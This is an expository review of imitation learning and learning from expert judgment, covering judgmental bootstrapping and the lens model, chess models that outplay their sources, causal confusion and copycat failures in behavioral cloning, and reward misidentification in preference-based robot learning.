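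Models can also generate think-aloud transcripts, but these may not resemble what people say. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compares recordings of students with the output of models told to reason like students. The models' output was too coherent, wordy and confident.

Two papers by Bo Zou and Chao Xu describe an attempt to collect an expert's reasoning about fiction and train a model on it. In *BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026), one of them was the expert and the other asked the questions. In about three hours of conversation, they talked through the expert's judgments on 20 topics, mainly in detective and mystery fiction. They then turned the recordings into written reasoning that kept the hesitations and self-corrections. The expert, working alone, also wrote out reasoning on the same topics.

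The questioner tries to find the expert's unstated assumptions. One way is to change an assumption and ask what would follow. Ericsson and Simon would be wary of using this to recover past thoughts, since the expert has to work out an answer to a hypothetical question. The answer is still useful because it is a new judgment on a new case. It can show how the expert would have rated an option that wasn't in the original story.

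Three language models, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then graded all 40 samples without being told which method had produced them.

| Quality, graded from 1 to 5 | Dialogue | Written alone |
|---|---|---|
| Natural signs of reasoning, such as hesitation and self-correction | 4.80 | 1.30 |
| Information for the length | 3.02 | 4.07 |
| Completeness of the reasoning | 2.91 | 2.63 |
| Stating premises that experts take for granted | 2.85 | 2.88 |
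| Testing claims by changing an assumption | 1.50 | 1.20 |

*Average scores from the three models. Only the first two differences are statistically significant.*

Zou and Xu emphasize the first row, where every dialogue scored higher than every written sample. But they kept the hesitations on purpose, so this result mostly shows that edited speech reads like speech. The hesitations also come from a conversation about a judgment, and may not match how the expert thought when first making it. The fourth row is closest to what the surgical studies measured, and it shows no gain.

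Zou and Xu offer several explanations for this. The grading instructions may have given credit for technical terms that only hint at a premise, the expert may state premises unusually well when writing alone, or the questioner may need training. A study with other pairs of people could test these explanations. Recording the expert speaking alone would also help, because the experiment added a questioner and replaced writing with speech at the same time.

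Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 100 samples from such dialogues. Their test came from a theory of good writing that *QUIET* (2026), a companion benchmark, summarizes. A good choice in a story should be surprising in itself but almost inevitable given everything else in the story. In symbols:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here X is the author's choice, Y is the set of constraints the story imposes, and H measures uncertainty. I is large when the choice is hard to predict without the constraints and easy to predict with them. For 20 pairs of options at a point in a story, Zou and Xu subtracted the model's value of I for the worse option from its value for the better one. The average difference grew from 14.37 before training to 23.94 after. On 20 pairs of factual options, the difference did not grow.

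The improvement has a p-value of 0.041, so chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about 4% of the time. But Zou and Xu tested the model at seven points during training and reported the one with the lowest p-value as their main result. If a method had no effect, seven independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 30% of the time. These tests were not independent, because they used the same 20 pairs and a single training run, so the real chance of a false positive is between 5% and 30%. In the method's favor, the average gap on the fiction pairs was above its starting value at all seven points.

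The model's loss on 11 samples held back from training rose from about 2.7 to 4.6, so it became worse at predicting the expert's recorded reasoning on new cases. Zou and Xu argue that this loss measures how well the model predicts exact wording, and that a model could learn the judgment without the wording.

The second measurement used passages from published fiction, so the team had not written the right answers itself. After training, the model gave these passages a lower probability, with the average log-probability per token falling from −2.89 to −3.70. The average fell slightly less for factual texts. Zou and Xu attribute this to a general narrowing of the model's predictions. But they also argue that a model that gets better at judging fiction must get better at writing it, because it uses the same probabilities for both. By that reasoning, the trained model should be less likely to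 write passages like the published ones.

They did not evaluate any writing by the trained model, because they could not easily tell better judgment from imitation of the training samples' style. In preliminary trials, small models trained on about 100 dialogues kept producing dialogue even when prompted for prose. They also did not train a second model on the expert's solo writing, which would have shown whether the questioner's work affected what a model learned.

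## Clinicians outperformed by models of their own judgments

For some tasks, a learner can do well without the expert reasoning that interviews and recorded dialogues are meant to add to the record. The strongest early evidence comes from clinical psychologists who rated psychiatric patients from test scores. A simple formula fitted to each psychologist's ratings usually predicted the correct diagnosis better than the psychologist did, although the fitting used no information about the diagnoses.

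Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalyzed ratings that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each rated 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics on an 11-step rating scale from least to most psychotic. They saw only each patient's scores on 11 scales of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. The hospitals had diagnosed all the patients as clearly psychotic (out of touch with reality) or clearly neurotic (an older term for conditions such as severe anxiety), and about half were psychotic.

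Meehl had picked this task because clinicians believed that the pattern across the scales was what mattered. If they were right, a formula that simply added up weighted scores should have done badly. Goldberg fitted exactly that kind of formula to each psychologist:

predicted rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₁x₁₁

The x's are the patient's scores on the 11 scales, and the b's are the weights that bring the formula's output closest to that psychologist's own ratings. This is behavioral cloning with a very simple policy, and some researchers in the 1960s called such weights the judge's "policy". Replacing a judge with a model of the judge later became known as *judgmental bootstrapping*. It is unrelated to the statistical method called bootstrapping, which resamples data.

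Goldberg measured accuracy by the correlation with the true diagnosis, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The psychologists averaged 0.28 and their models 0.31. The gain was small but consistent, as 25 of the 29 models (86%) were more accurate than the psychologist they came from.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best linear formula, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |
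| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average rating | 0.33 |
| Typical model | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Least accurate model | 0.16 |
| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |

A formula can look good on the cases used to fit it, so Goldberg also fitted the models on some profiles and tested them on the rest. When he fitted them on half the profiles, the models still won 86% of the comparisons. When he used a tenth, or 86 profiles, they won 72%. But the result varied between hospitals. In one group of 200 patients, all 29 models beat their psychologists when fitted on the whole group. In another group of 181, the psychologists averaged 0.20 and the models 0.13.

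### Why the copy can beat the original

Goldberg's explanation is that people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on different days, and this random variation can only make the ratings less accurate. The regression averages over hundreds of ratings, so it keeps the weights the psychologist tends to use and drops most of the random variation.

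The *lens model*, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, makes this precise. It treats the judgment and the truth as two separate functions of the same cues. The judge's accuracy r is then

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- *r* is the correlation between the judgments and the truth.
- *Re* is how well the best linear formula predicts the truth from the cues (e stands for environment).
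- *Rs* is how well a linear formula predicts the judge's own judgments from the cues (s stands for subject).
- *G* is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas, so it is high when the judge weights the cues in roughly the right way.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge has some valid knowledge that the linear formula misses.

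The model of the judge always applies its weights the same way, so its accuracy is G·Re. Suppose Re is 0.6, Rs is 0.7, G is 0.95 and C is 0. The judge's accuracy is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.40, while the model's is 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.57. The judge would outperform the model only if C were above about 0.30.

In Goldberg's data, the averages were 0.68 for G, 0.46 for Re, 0.77 for Rs and 0.08 for C. With these values, the equation implies that the models lost about 0.05 in accuracy by dropping the psychologists' valid nonlinear knowledge and gained about 0.07 by being perfectly consistent. The psychologists did know something about patterns across the scales, but inconsistency lowered their accuracy more than this knowledge raised it.

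Researchers usually call Rs "consistency", which is a little misleading, because even a judge who perfectly followed a rule that a linear formula couldn't fit would have an Rs below 1. Goldberg cites a decade of earlier studies in which linear formulas predicted judges about as well as the judges' own repeated judgments did, which suggests that most of the leftover variation was noise. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists cancels random errors, as modeling a judge does, and a model of the average did slightly worse than the average itself. This also suggests noise, but averaging cancels each psychologist's stable quirks as well, so the comparison cannot separate quirks from random errors. Having the psychologists rate some profiles twice would have separated them.

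The average of 29 psychologists' judgments (0.35) was also more accurate than the typical model (0.31), so asking more people can work better than modeling one. It takes far more work, because everyone has to judge every case.

### Results from other tasks

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined lens model results for 259 tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and their models' was estimated at 0.64. This estimate probably overstates the models' accuracy, because it was calculated from G·Re and not measured on new cases. In about a quarter of the tasks, each judge made 25 judgments or fewer, which is not many for fitting a formula. In Goldberg's group of 200 patients, the share of models that outperformed their clinicians fell from 100% to 62% when he fitted them on only 33 profiles and tested them on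 the others.

Most of those tasks were laboratory exercises, often with two or three cues. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) included only tasks resembling real decisions and excluded studies that gave the judges feedback. Across 52 tasks, the models' average advantage was 0.07, and they outperformed the judges in 42. This agrees with an older analysis, *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, which concluded that modeling a judge helps slightly under almost any realistic conditions.

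The evidence on experts is weaker. Kaufmann and Wittmann found that models had an average gain of 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, with a 95% confidence interval for experts of −0.07 to 0.10. When they corrected for measurement error, using a somewhat smaller set of studies, the gains were larger and experts seemed to benefit more than novices. Only one study in their collection gave experts and novices the same tasks. It included just four weather forecasters, who performed as well as their models. Experts outperformed their models in a few other tasks, including one in which agency managers predicted which life insurance salesmen would succeed.

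Karelaia and Hogarth also found that models had a smaller advantage over judges with more expertise. They suggest that experts can use nonlinear knowledge that the model leaves out. In their data, C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices.

The method is most useful where nobody has recorded the outcomes. With enough outcomes, fitting the formula to them directly works better, as the 0.46 at the top of Goldberg's results suggests. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) revived the idea for populations that lack training data. They combine a predictive model from one domain with expert judgment to generate the missing data.

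### What Goldberg's records contained

Goldberg thought that if his findings held for other kinds of judgment, there would rarely be a reason to keep using the person instead of the model. But his records were unusually complete, because the model received the same 11 numbers the psychologists saw. In a clinic, the psychologists would also have met the patient and might have used cues that test scores don't record. In other fields, it is a serious problem when demonstrators know something the learner cannot see.

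Someone also had to describe each patient in numbers first. One of Goldberg's examples is a psychologist at a suicide prevention center who codes cues from a telephone call, such as whether the caller has a weapon and how serious any earlier attempts were. A model could weigh these cues, but the psychologist would still have to draw them out of the conversation. Finding the cues in an image is likewise a large part of a radiologist's skill.

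Karelaia and Hogarth's results suggest that this part matters. They compared tasks in which the experimenter supplied the cues with tasks in which the judges had to find or infer them. Among tasks with more than three cues, the judges' average accuracy was 0.46 when they were given the cues and 0.62 when they had to find them. Across tasks with any number of cues, C was also higher when judges found the cues, probably because they used information that the researchers had left out of their formulas. Other differences between the two groups of tasks may explain part of the gap.

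The cases also covered a narrow range. Every patient was clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, and the "new" profiles came from the same hospitals as the ones used for fitting. No patient had a brain tumor or had ticked the answers at random. A psychologist who learned of such a fact would ignore the profile, but the formula has no term for it, and a regression could not estimate a reliable weight for it from one case in 861. Spotting that case would also barely raise the psychologist's measured accuracy, because one case hardly changes a correlation over 861.

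Finally, a linear model can predict a judge's answers well even if the judge does not think linearly. Goldberg describes a 1961 experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned to judge 180 combinations of size, shape and color. The experimenters made the correct answer depend on how the features combined, so no linear formula could be exactly right. After training, one participant's answers had a correlation of 0.84 with the correct answers, compared with 0.89 for a linear model of that participant's answers.

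The weights also reveal little about the judge's thinking, because very different weights can give similar predictions. One formula in Goldberg's paper adds three MMPI scales, subtracts two others and ignores the remaining six. It reached 0.44, better than any psychologist or their models and almost as good as the best possible linear formula. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979) discusses using equal weights of this kind for practical decisions, including which bullet the Denver police should use.

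Judges may not give each cue a fixed weight. When several cues carry much the same information, a judge can rely on different ones for different patients. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that the usual lens model analysis cannot detect this, since it estimates a single set of weights for all cases. Goldberg calls the models "paramorphic", meaning that they reproduce a judge's answers but not necessarily the process behind them.

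### When there is little skill to copy

A model of a judge is only useful if the judge's weights are worth keeping. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when to trust experienced people's intuitions. They expected to disagree, because Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options, while Kahneman had spent much of his career on errors of intuition. As a young man, Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he felt sure of his assessments even though the results showed they predicted almost nothing.

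They agreed on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person needs an adequate opportunity to learn them through practice and good feedback. Nurses who care for newborns can meet both, because early signs of infection exist and a nurse sees many sick infants. A stock trader probably fails the first, since a stock's price should already reflect any public information that would predict it.

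Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that sorted occupations by how well experienced people perform. Livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters did well, while stockbrokers, court judges and clinical psychologists did badly. Poor performance can come from scarce feedback, as with the psychologist at Goldberg's suicide prevention center, which hears only occasionally whether a caller went on to attempt suicide.

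The same person can also be skilled at one task and not at another. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Anyone choosing an expert's records to train a model would therefore have to assess the expert's skill at each kind of task separately. The expert's confidence would not help much, because people often feel just as sure of intuitions that aren't based on skill.

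Outcomes can be misleading too. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease. His records would have shown a long run of correct predictions. A model trained on those records would have learned to copy him, and checking its predictions against his patients' outcomes would not have exposed the mistake.

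### Chess models that outplayed their sources

Chess easily meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, and players have ratings, so researchers can check whether a model plays better than the players it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. They trained three models, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The first two reached ratings of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data.

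They did so only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favors its most likely option. Suppose 60 out of 100 players find the good move in some position and the other 40 make various blunders. A model that picks moves in the same proportions will blunder 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it will almost always pick the most common move, which here is the good one. Zhang and colleagues proved that, if every player contributes equally in every position, a perfect imitator that keeps the original proportions cannot beat the best player it learned from.

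This is close to averaging Goldberg's 29 psychologists, and it has the same weakness. If 60 of the players make the same mistake, the low-temperature model will make it nearly every time. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because the players' moves were too similar. They did find less variety in this data, although they could measure it only in positions that came up often. They also say their results show that errors were removed, but give no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

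In a follow-up that tested factual knowledge instead of chess, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on paragraphs by simulated experts about a fictional world. With 100 experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, because the experts' mistakes were random and independent and the right answer was usually still the most common one. Real people often share misconceptions, but Abreu and colleagues found that a model can still outdo its sources if each expert writes mostly about what they know. With enough such experts, the model reached high accuracy even when each one knew only a small part of the facts.

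Some evidence for this second route comes from chess. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) trains separate models on the games of individual grandmasters and combines them. The combination played better than one built the same way from randomly shuffled games, so the gain came from keeping each grandmaster's games together and not just from having several models.

Newer imitation models also play much better than the 2024 ones. In a 200-game match, *CHSM8* (2026) beat the model trained on players rated up to 1500 by 163 wins to 7, with 30 draws, though a large gap was to be expected because that model was trained on much weaker players. The same project then trained 14 more versions, each on the moves of one top player, past or present. Thirteen of them predicted their player's moves in new games more accurately than the general model did, but never by more than 3.2 percentage points. The general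 model had already learned most of what these versions could predict about each player.

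## Driving programs that copy actions for the wrong reasons

Each action a driver takes affects what the driver sees next, whereas a psychologist's rating of one patient does not change the next patient's test scores. Recordings of a driver therefore contain traces of the driver's earlier actions, and a program trained on the recordings can learn to act on these traces instead of the driver's reasons.

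De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explained the problem with an imaginary car. A camera inside it records the road and the dashboard while a person drives, and a light on the dashboard comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Behavioral cloning trains two identical networks, one on the full images and one on the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's recorded actions well. On the road, the network trained with the dashboard covered brakes for pedestrians. The one trained on the full images drives worse, despite having more information, because it brakes only when the brake light is already on.

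This is *causal confusion*, in which the learner relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. The chest drains misled the X-ray network in a similar way, because doctors insert a drain after the diagnosis, just as the light comes on after the driver brakes. But a driving program's own actions determine whether the light comes on, while the X-ray network had no effect on the images it received.

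### A shortcut that is right 98% of the time

Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes ten times for 20 frames each, which makes 20 switches between braking and not braking. The light in each frame shows what the driver did in the frame before. A program that repeats that action is wrong only at the 20 switches, so it matches the driver in 98% of frames. A program that based its actions on the road and matched the driver in 95% of frames would score lower.

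But once the copying program is driving, it never starts to brake. The light is off, so the program does not brake, which keeps the light off. Testing it on other recordings of the same driver would not reveal this failure, because the shortcut works equally well there. The recordings contain a better rule, since only the road predicts the switches between braking and not braking. But learning that rule would raise accuracy by at most two percentage points, so training can come close to the best possible score without it.

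The program fails on the road because of *distribution shift*, the difference between the situations in its training records and those it meets when it acts. In the recordings, a pedestrian close ahead nearly always appears together with a lit brake light, because the driver has already reacted. When the program drives, the pedestrian is close and the light is off. Distribution shift can also cause errors without a misleading cue like the brake light. A program that drifts slightly toward the curb reaches positions the human driver never recorded, makes larger errors there and drifts further.

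### Observing the light and setting it

To find out whether the light affects the driver, somebody could switch it on and off from outside and watch what the driver does. This is an *intervention*, which researchers write as do(X). Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain how this differs from ordinary observation using the example of a lawn sprinkler that makes a pavement slippery. The season affects both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains, so days when it ran for ten minutes also differ from other days in rainfall. If the farmer sets it to ten minutes regardless of the season, its running time is no longer linked to rainfall.

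In the 1,000 frames above, the light is on in 200, and the driver is braking in 190 of those. The light is off in the other 800, and the driver is braking in 10. So

P(brake | light on) = 0.95 and P(brake | light off) = 0.0125.

Now suppose somebody wires the light to a separate switch and flips it at random. The driver ignores it and brakes as often as before:

P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake | do(light off)) = 0.20.

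The light predicts braking very well but has no effect on it. De Haan and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, a learner that correctly predicts the expert's actions under every intervention of this kind has identified the right causes.

Better statistical analysis of the recordings alone may not be enough to identify what caused the expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues tested this on MountainCar, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They gave the learner the two real causes of the expert's action, plus the expert's previous action as a distraction. The real causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the next action, and the distraction carried 0.65, more than the weaker real cause. A common method for finding causes tests whether each input adds information once the previous situation and action are known. None of the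 three added more than 0.03 bits, because in MountainCar the previous situation and action completely determine the next situation. The method would therefore rule out all three inputs, including the two real causes.

### More history and worse driving

A single camera frame does not show how fast other cars are moving, so giving a driving program some history seems sensible. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two programs to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Both programs received a view of the scene from above, and one also received the path its own car had taken.

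| Input | Perplexity on held-back recordings | Distance driven | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |

*Lower perplexity means better prediction of the expert's actions. The paper gives no unit for distance.*

The program with history predicted the expert better but drove about half as far and had almost twice as many collisions. The collision counts varied a lot (±5.72 with history and ±2.55 without), so they are weak evidence on their own. De Haan and colleagues regard the results together as strong evidence of causal confusion. The results fit that explanation, but Wang and colleagues had not diagnosed the cause, and a program with more inputs may also encounter more situations that look unfamiliar.

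De Haan and colleagues' own experiments isolate the cause better. They took five simple control tasks and games and added the expert's previous action to the learner's input. In the Atari games, they printed it as a number in the corner of the screen. In Pong, the learner given the number predicted the expert's moves more accurately than the learner without it, but played worse. Across the tasks, learners given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it or never caught up. The expert in all these experiments was a program trained by reinforcement learning, so the results show how cloning can fail, but not how often it fails this way with human demonstrations.

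Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, showed that even when the previous action isn't displayed on the screen, a learner that sees two consecutive frames can often infer it from what changed between them. If the expert's actions also tend to persist, repeating the last one becomes an easy shortcut. The researchers called this the *copycat problem*.

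To detect it, they trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. On all six simulated robots, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. The prediction error for the expert was about 3 times the clone's on HalfCheetah, a running robot, and 38 times the clone's on a humanoid. Some HalfCheetah clones never started to move. Clones with more predictable actions tended to fall further short of the expert.

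### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

The best-known remedy for distribution shift is *DAgger*, which Stéphane Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. It starts by letting an ordinary clone act. The expert then gives the right action for each situation the clone reached. These answers go into the training data, a new clone learns from the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats.

In the car, the copying program would soon approach a pedestrian with its brake light off, and the expert would answer "brake". Ordinary driving contains few such frames, but each one is evidence against using the brake light to decide when to brake. The expert's answers are useful because they address the learner's own errors. Researchers later applied this idea to individual steps in a model's mathematical solutions.

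DAgger can need many answers from the expert. When de Haan and colleagues ran it on learners that saw the previous action, it took hundreds of answers to reach a good score on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. It also requires an expert who can judge situations on demand, and someone has to let a faulty program run to produce those situations.

### Searching for the real causes

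De Haan and colleagues wanted to ask fewer questions by testing possible causes directly. If n features describe a situation, each one may or may not be a cause, which gives 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. Three features give 8 sets, and 30 features give more than a billion.

They therefore trained a single network to act as the policy for every set:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here X is the list of features, and G is a list of ones and zeros with one entry per feature. Multiplying them (⊙) hides every feature whose entry in G is zero. Training uses a new random G for each example, so the network learns to predict the expert's action from the features that remain. After training, setting the brake light's entry to zero produces a policy that ignores the light.

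The recordings cannot show which G is right, so the next step adds new information, in one of two ways:

- *Expert queries.* The researchers find situations in which the policies disagree most, ask the expert what to do there, and favor the sets of causes that match the answers.
- *Trial runs.* They let policies with different sets of causes act, record only the total score of each run, and estimate how much each feature helps when it is visible.

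The search estimates a separate weight for each of the n features, so it learns n numbers instead of testing 2ⁿ sets of features. This assumes that the features contribute more or less independently, so a feature that helped only in combination with another would be harder to find.

Using trial runs, the method identified the right causes on MountainCar and Hopper, and after tens of runs its score approached that of a learner that had never seen the previous action. GAIL, a rival method that trains a learner by comparing its behavior in the environment with the expert's, needed about 1,500 runs to do as well on Hopper. For the three Atari games, another network first compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. The method then did as well as a learner without the distraction in Pong and UpNDown, and did better than the confused clone in Enduro.

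Querying the expert closed only part of the gap on MountainCar and Hopper, though it took far fewer queries than DAgger. It did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues believe this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for the score. That is plausible, since a policy can agree with the expert in nearly every frame of Pong and still miss the ball. But ordinary recordings do not contain a score, and collecting one on real roads would mean letting bad policies drive.

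The search also needs features that correspond to separate things in the world. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the MountainCar features so that each number combined all of them, the score with expert queries fell from −140 to −165. Images already have this problem, because no single pixel represents a pedestrian. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) doesn't use separated features and reports better generalization than an ordinary clone. But its image network produces 153,600 numbers per picture, far too many to test every subset.

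### What else the expert can supply

Sometimes people already know which feature is misleading. Wen and colleagues knew it was the previous action, so they trained a network not to copy it. This network summarizes the recent frames, and a second network is trained to recover the previous action from the summary. Training rewards the first network for making this difficult. The second network also receives the correct next action, so the summary has to hide only what that action doesn't already reveal about the previous one. Hiding everything about the previous action would remove information needed to choose the next one, because the two are usually the same. Wen and colleagues report significantly better performance on simulated robots, without asking experts new questions or doing trial runs.

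*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which experimenters control how each demonstration begins. If they vary the starting positions of the car and the pedestrian, the driver's first actions change too. If a brake light does not depend on these positions at the start, the positions cannot be influencing the driver through it, so the method hides the light from the learner. The method never hides a real cause if its assumptions hold, one of which is that misleading features do not fool the expert. It handles only misleading features that the learner can see, so it cannot help if the driver brakes because of a horn that the camera did not record.

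A newer approach records where the expert looks. For *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tracked people's eyes during 1,160 minutes of Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. They added a second loss to behavioral cloning, which penalizes the network when the parts of the image that activate it most differ from the parts the person looked at. The eye tracker is needed only during training.

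The gaze-trained players scored 27.1% higher than ordinary clones on average across 15 games when the previous action was printed on the screen, and 13.0% higher when the screen was unaltered. In the driving simulator, gaze improved the driving score by 8.2% on routes from the demonstrations and by 8.5% on new ones. The team trained only one model with each method, so some of this improvement could be luck. The much larger figures in the paper's abstract, 179% for Atari and 76% for driving, compare the gain from gaze with the gains from other methods, not the scores themselves.

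Training on gaze did not remove all the harm caused by the distracting number either. In 11 of the 15 games, the gaze-trained player with the number still scored lower than an ordinary clone without it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also say they did not design the method for the copycat problem. Gaze data can show that a driver looked at the road and not at the dashboard, but a learner that sees several frames can work out the car's last action from the road itself.

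Experts can also point out what matters. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) asked people to stick small markers on the relevant objects before demonstrating a task to a robot arm, and to name the objects aloud as they worked. Software used this information to black out the rest of each image while the policy learned. Another network then learned to extract the same features from unedited images, so the trained robot needed neither markers nor speech.

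Ten volunteers taught a robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes they gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations, or about 9 with markers and speech. Dai and colleagues trained policies on seven minutes of each type of demonstration. The robot succeeded in more than 77% of tests when trained with markers and speech and about 40% when trained without them, even though it had seen fewer demonstrations with them. The tests covered only nine arrangements of the objects, each repeated with three trained policies, and eight of the ten volunteers had interacted with robots before.

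The volunteers could easily tell that the cup and the machine mattered, but the mammogram readers who sensed a cancer that nobody could see would not have known where to put a marker. Eye tracking might still record something useful because it doesn't depend on the expert knowing the cue, but a gaze point shows only where a person looked, not what they noticed.

### Preferences can mislead a reward model too

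Instead of demonstrating a task, a person can compare two attempts and choose the better one. A *reward model* then learns to score attempts so that the preferred one usually scores higher. The standard formula turns the scores r of attempts A and B into a probability:

P(person prefers B) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If B scores 2 points more than A, the model predicts about an 88% chance that B will be preferred. Reinforcement learning can then train a policy to get high scores from the model. The comparisons provide some of the evaluation standards that demonstrations lack, but they can also cause confusion.

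Tien, He and colleagues tested this on three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They generated 52,326 comparisons per task from a known, correct reward, so the comparisons contained no human error.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the correct reward |
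|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, most attempts brought the spoon toward the mouth from the front. Moving the spoon further back usually brought it closer to the mouth, so the reward model learned to reward moving back. The trained robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun, because fast movement had coincided slightly more often with high reward in the training data.

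Reinforcement learning makes such errors worse because it searches for whatever scores highest, including behavior unlike anything in the comparisons. In all three tasks, the reward models scored the failed policies higher than the successful ones. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot. It did not help with feeding, where the spoon's position was relevant but the model had learned the wrong rule for using it.

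*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this *reward confusion* and distinguishes it from cases in which a policy learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. In one such case, a game always placed a coin at the right-hand end of the level, so policies trained on it could learn to run right instead of looking for the coin.

### Whether more data would solve the problem

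Many of these experiments are several years old and used small networks, which leaves open whether causal confusion would disappear with much more data. Dai and colleagues argue that more data cannot help if two inputs always vary together, like age and arrival by ambulance in the hypothetical doctor's records. If a cup always stands 10 centimeters to the right of a bowl, a million more demonstrations with the same arrangement would not show which object the robot should use as its guide, but a few with the bowl somewhere else would.

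Real inputs are rarely tied together this strictly, so the question also needs an experiment. The best one so far is in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026). They wrote scripts that move simulated robot arms in a human-like way, with smooth, varied movements and occasional mistakes. Their simulator produces up to 200,000 steps per second, so a network can train indefinitely without reusing a demonstration.

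Even so, giving a policy a history of past states could lower its success rate. The policy with history predicted the demonstrated actions more accurately, as in the driving results from 2019, and overfitting could not explain its failures because the data never ran out. Park and Levine suggest that the policy may be copying its previous action, or that its larger input may make it more vulnerable to distribution shift, but they leave the question open. Wen and colleagues' test, which measures how well earlier actions predict later ones, could help decide between these explanations.

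Park and Levine also ran an experiment without history, in which they multiplied some of the inputs, such as the position coordinates, by 10 or by 0.1. This changed no information, and the resulting policies had almost identical errors on the demonstrations, but their success rates differed widely. Their errors in the situations they reached themselves distinguished them better. So even with unlimited demonstrations, several policies fit equally well, and an arbitrary choice of scale affected which one the network learned.

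But their demonstrations all came from the same scripts, so the experiment tests quantity more than variety. Large collections of real robot data are more varied, but they combine many smaller datasets. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces shortcuts in such collections to a lack of diversity within each dataset and sharp differences between them. If one laboratory films only drawers, always from the left, and another films only cups, always from the right, a robot can identify its task from the camera angle alone. Adding a third laboratory with its own habits would make the collection larger, but the camera angle would still be linked to the task.

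Balancing the data better can help even if it leaves fewer demonstrations. In an experiment for *CUPID* (2025), a robot learned to take a book from a shelf by pulling it horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. Each movement appeared more often with one background color, so the robot could learn to choose the movement by the color. CUPID identified the demonstrations that were causing failures, mainly horizontal pulls in front of a white background. After the researchers removed half the demonstrations, the robot succeeded 84% of the time in a test with a white background.

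This was possible because the original demonstrations included examples of each movement with each color. Ordinary driving would provide hardly any examples of braking without a visible brake light, however much of it was recorded, because the light comes on whenever anyone brakes. Someone would have to cover the light or record a driver whose bulb had burned out.

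## Demonstrators who know something the learner cannot see

In the driving recordings, the pedestrian who made the driver brake was always in the picture, so a learner could in principle have found the right rule. If the driver had braked for a car horn instead, the pictures would have shown no trace of it. When an expert acts on information the learner lacks, the learner can reproduce the recorded behavior perfectly and still do badly, and its estimate of how well it will do can also be far off.

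### A prize in one box and a frog in the other

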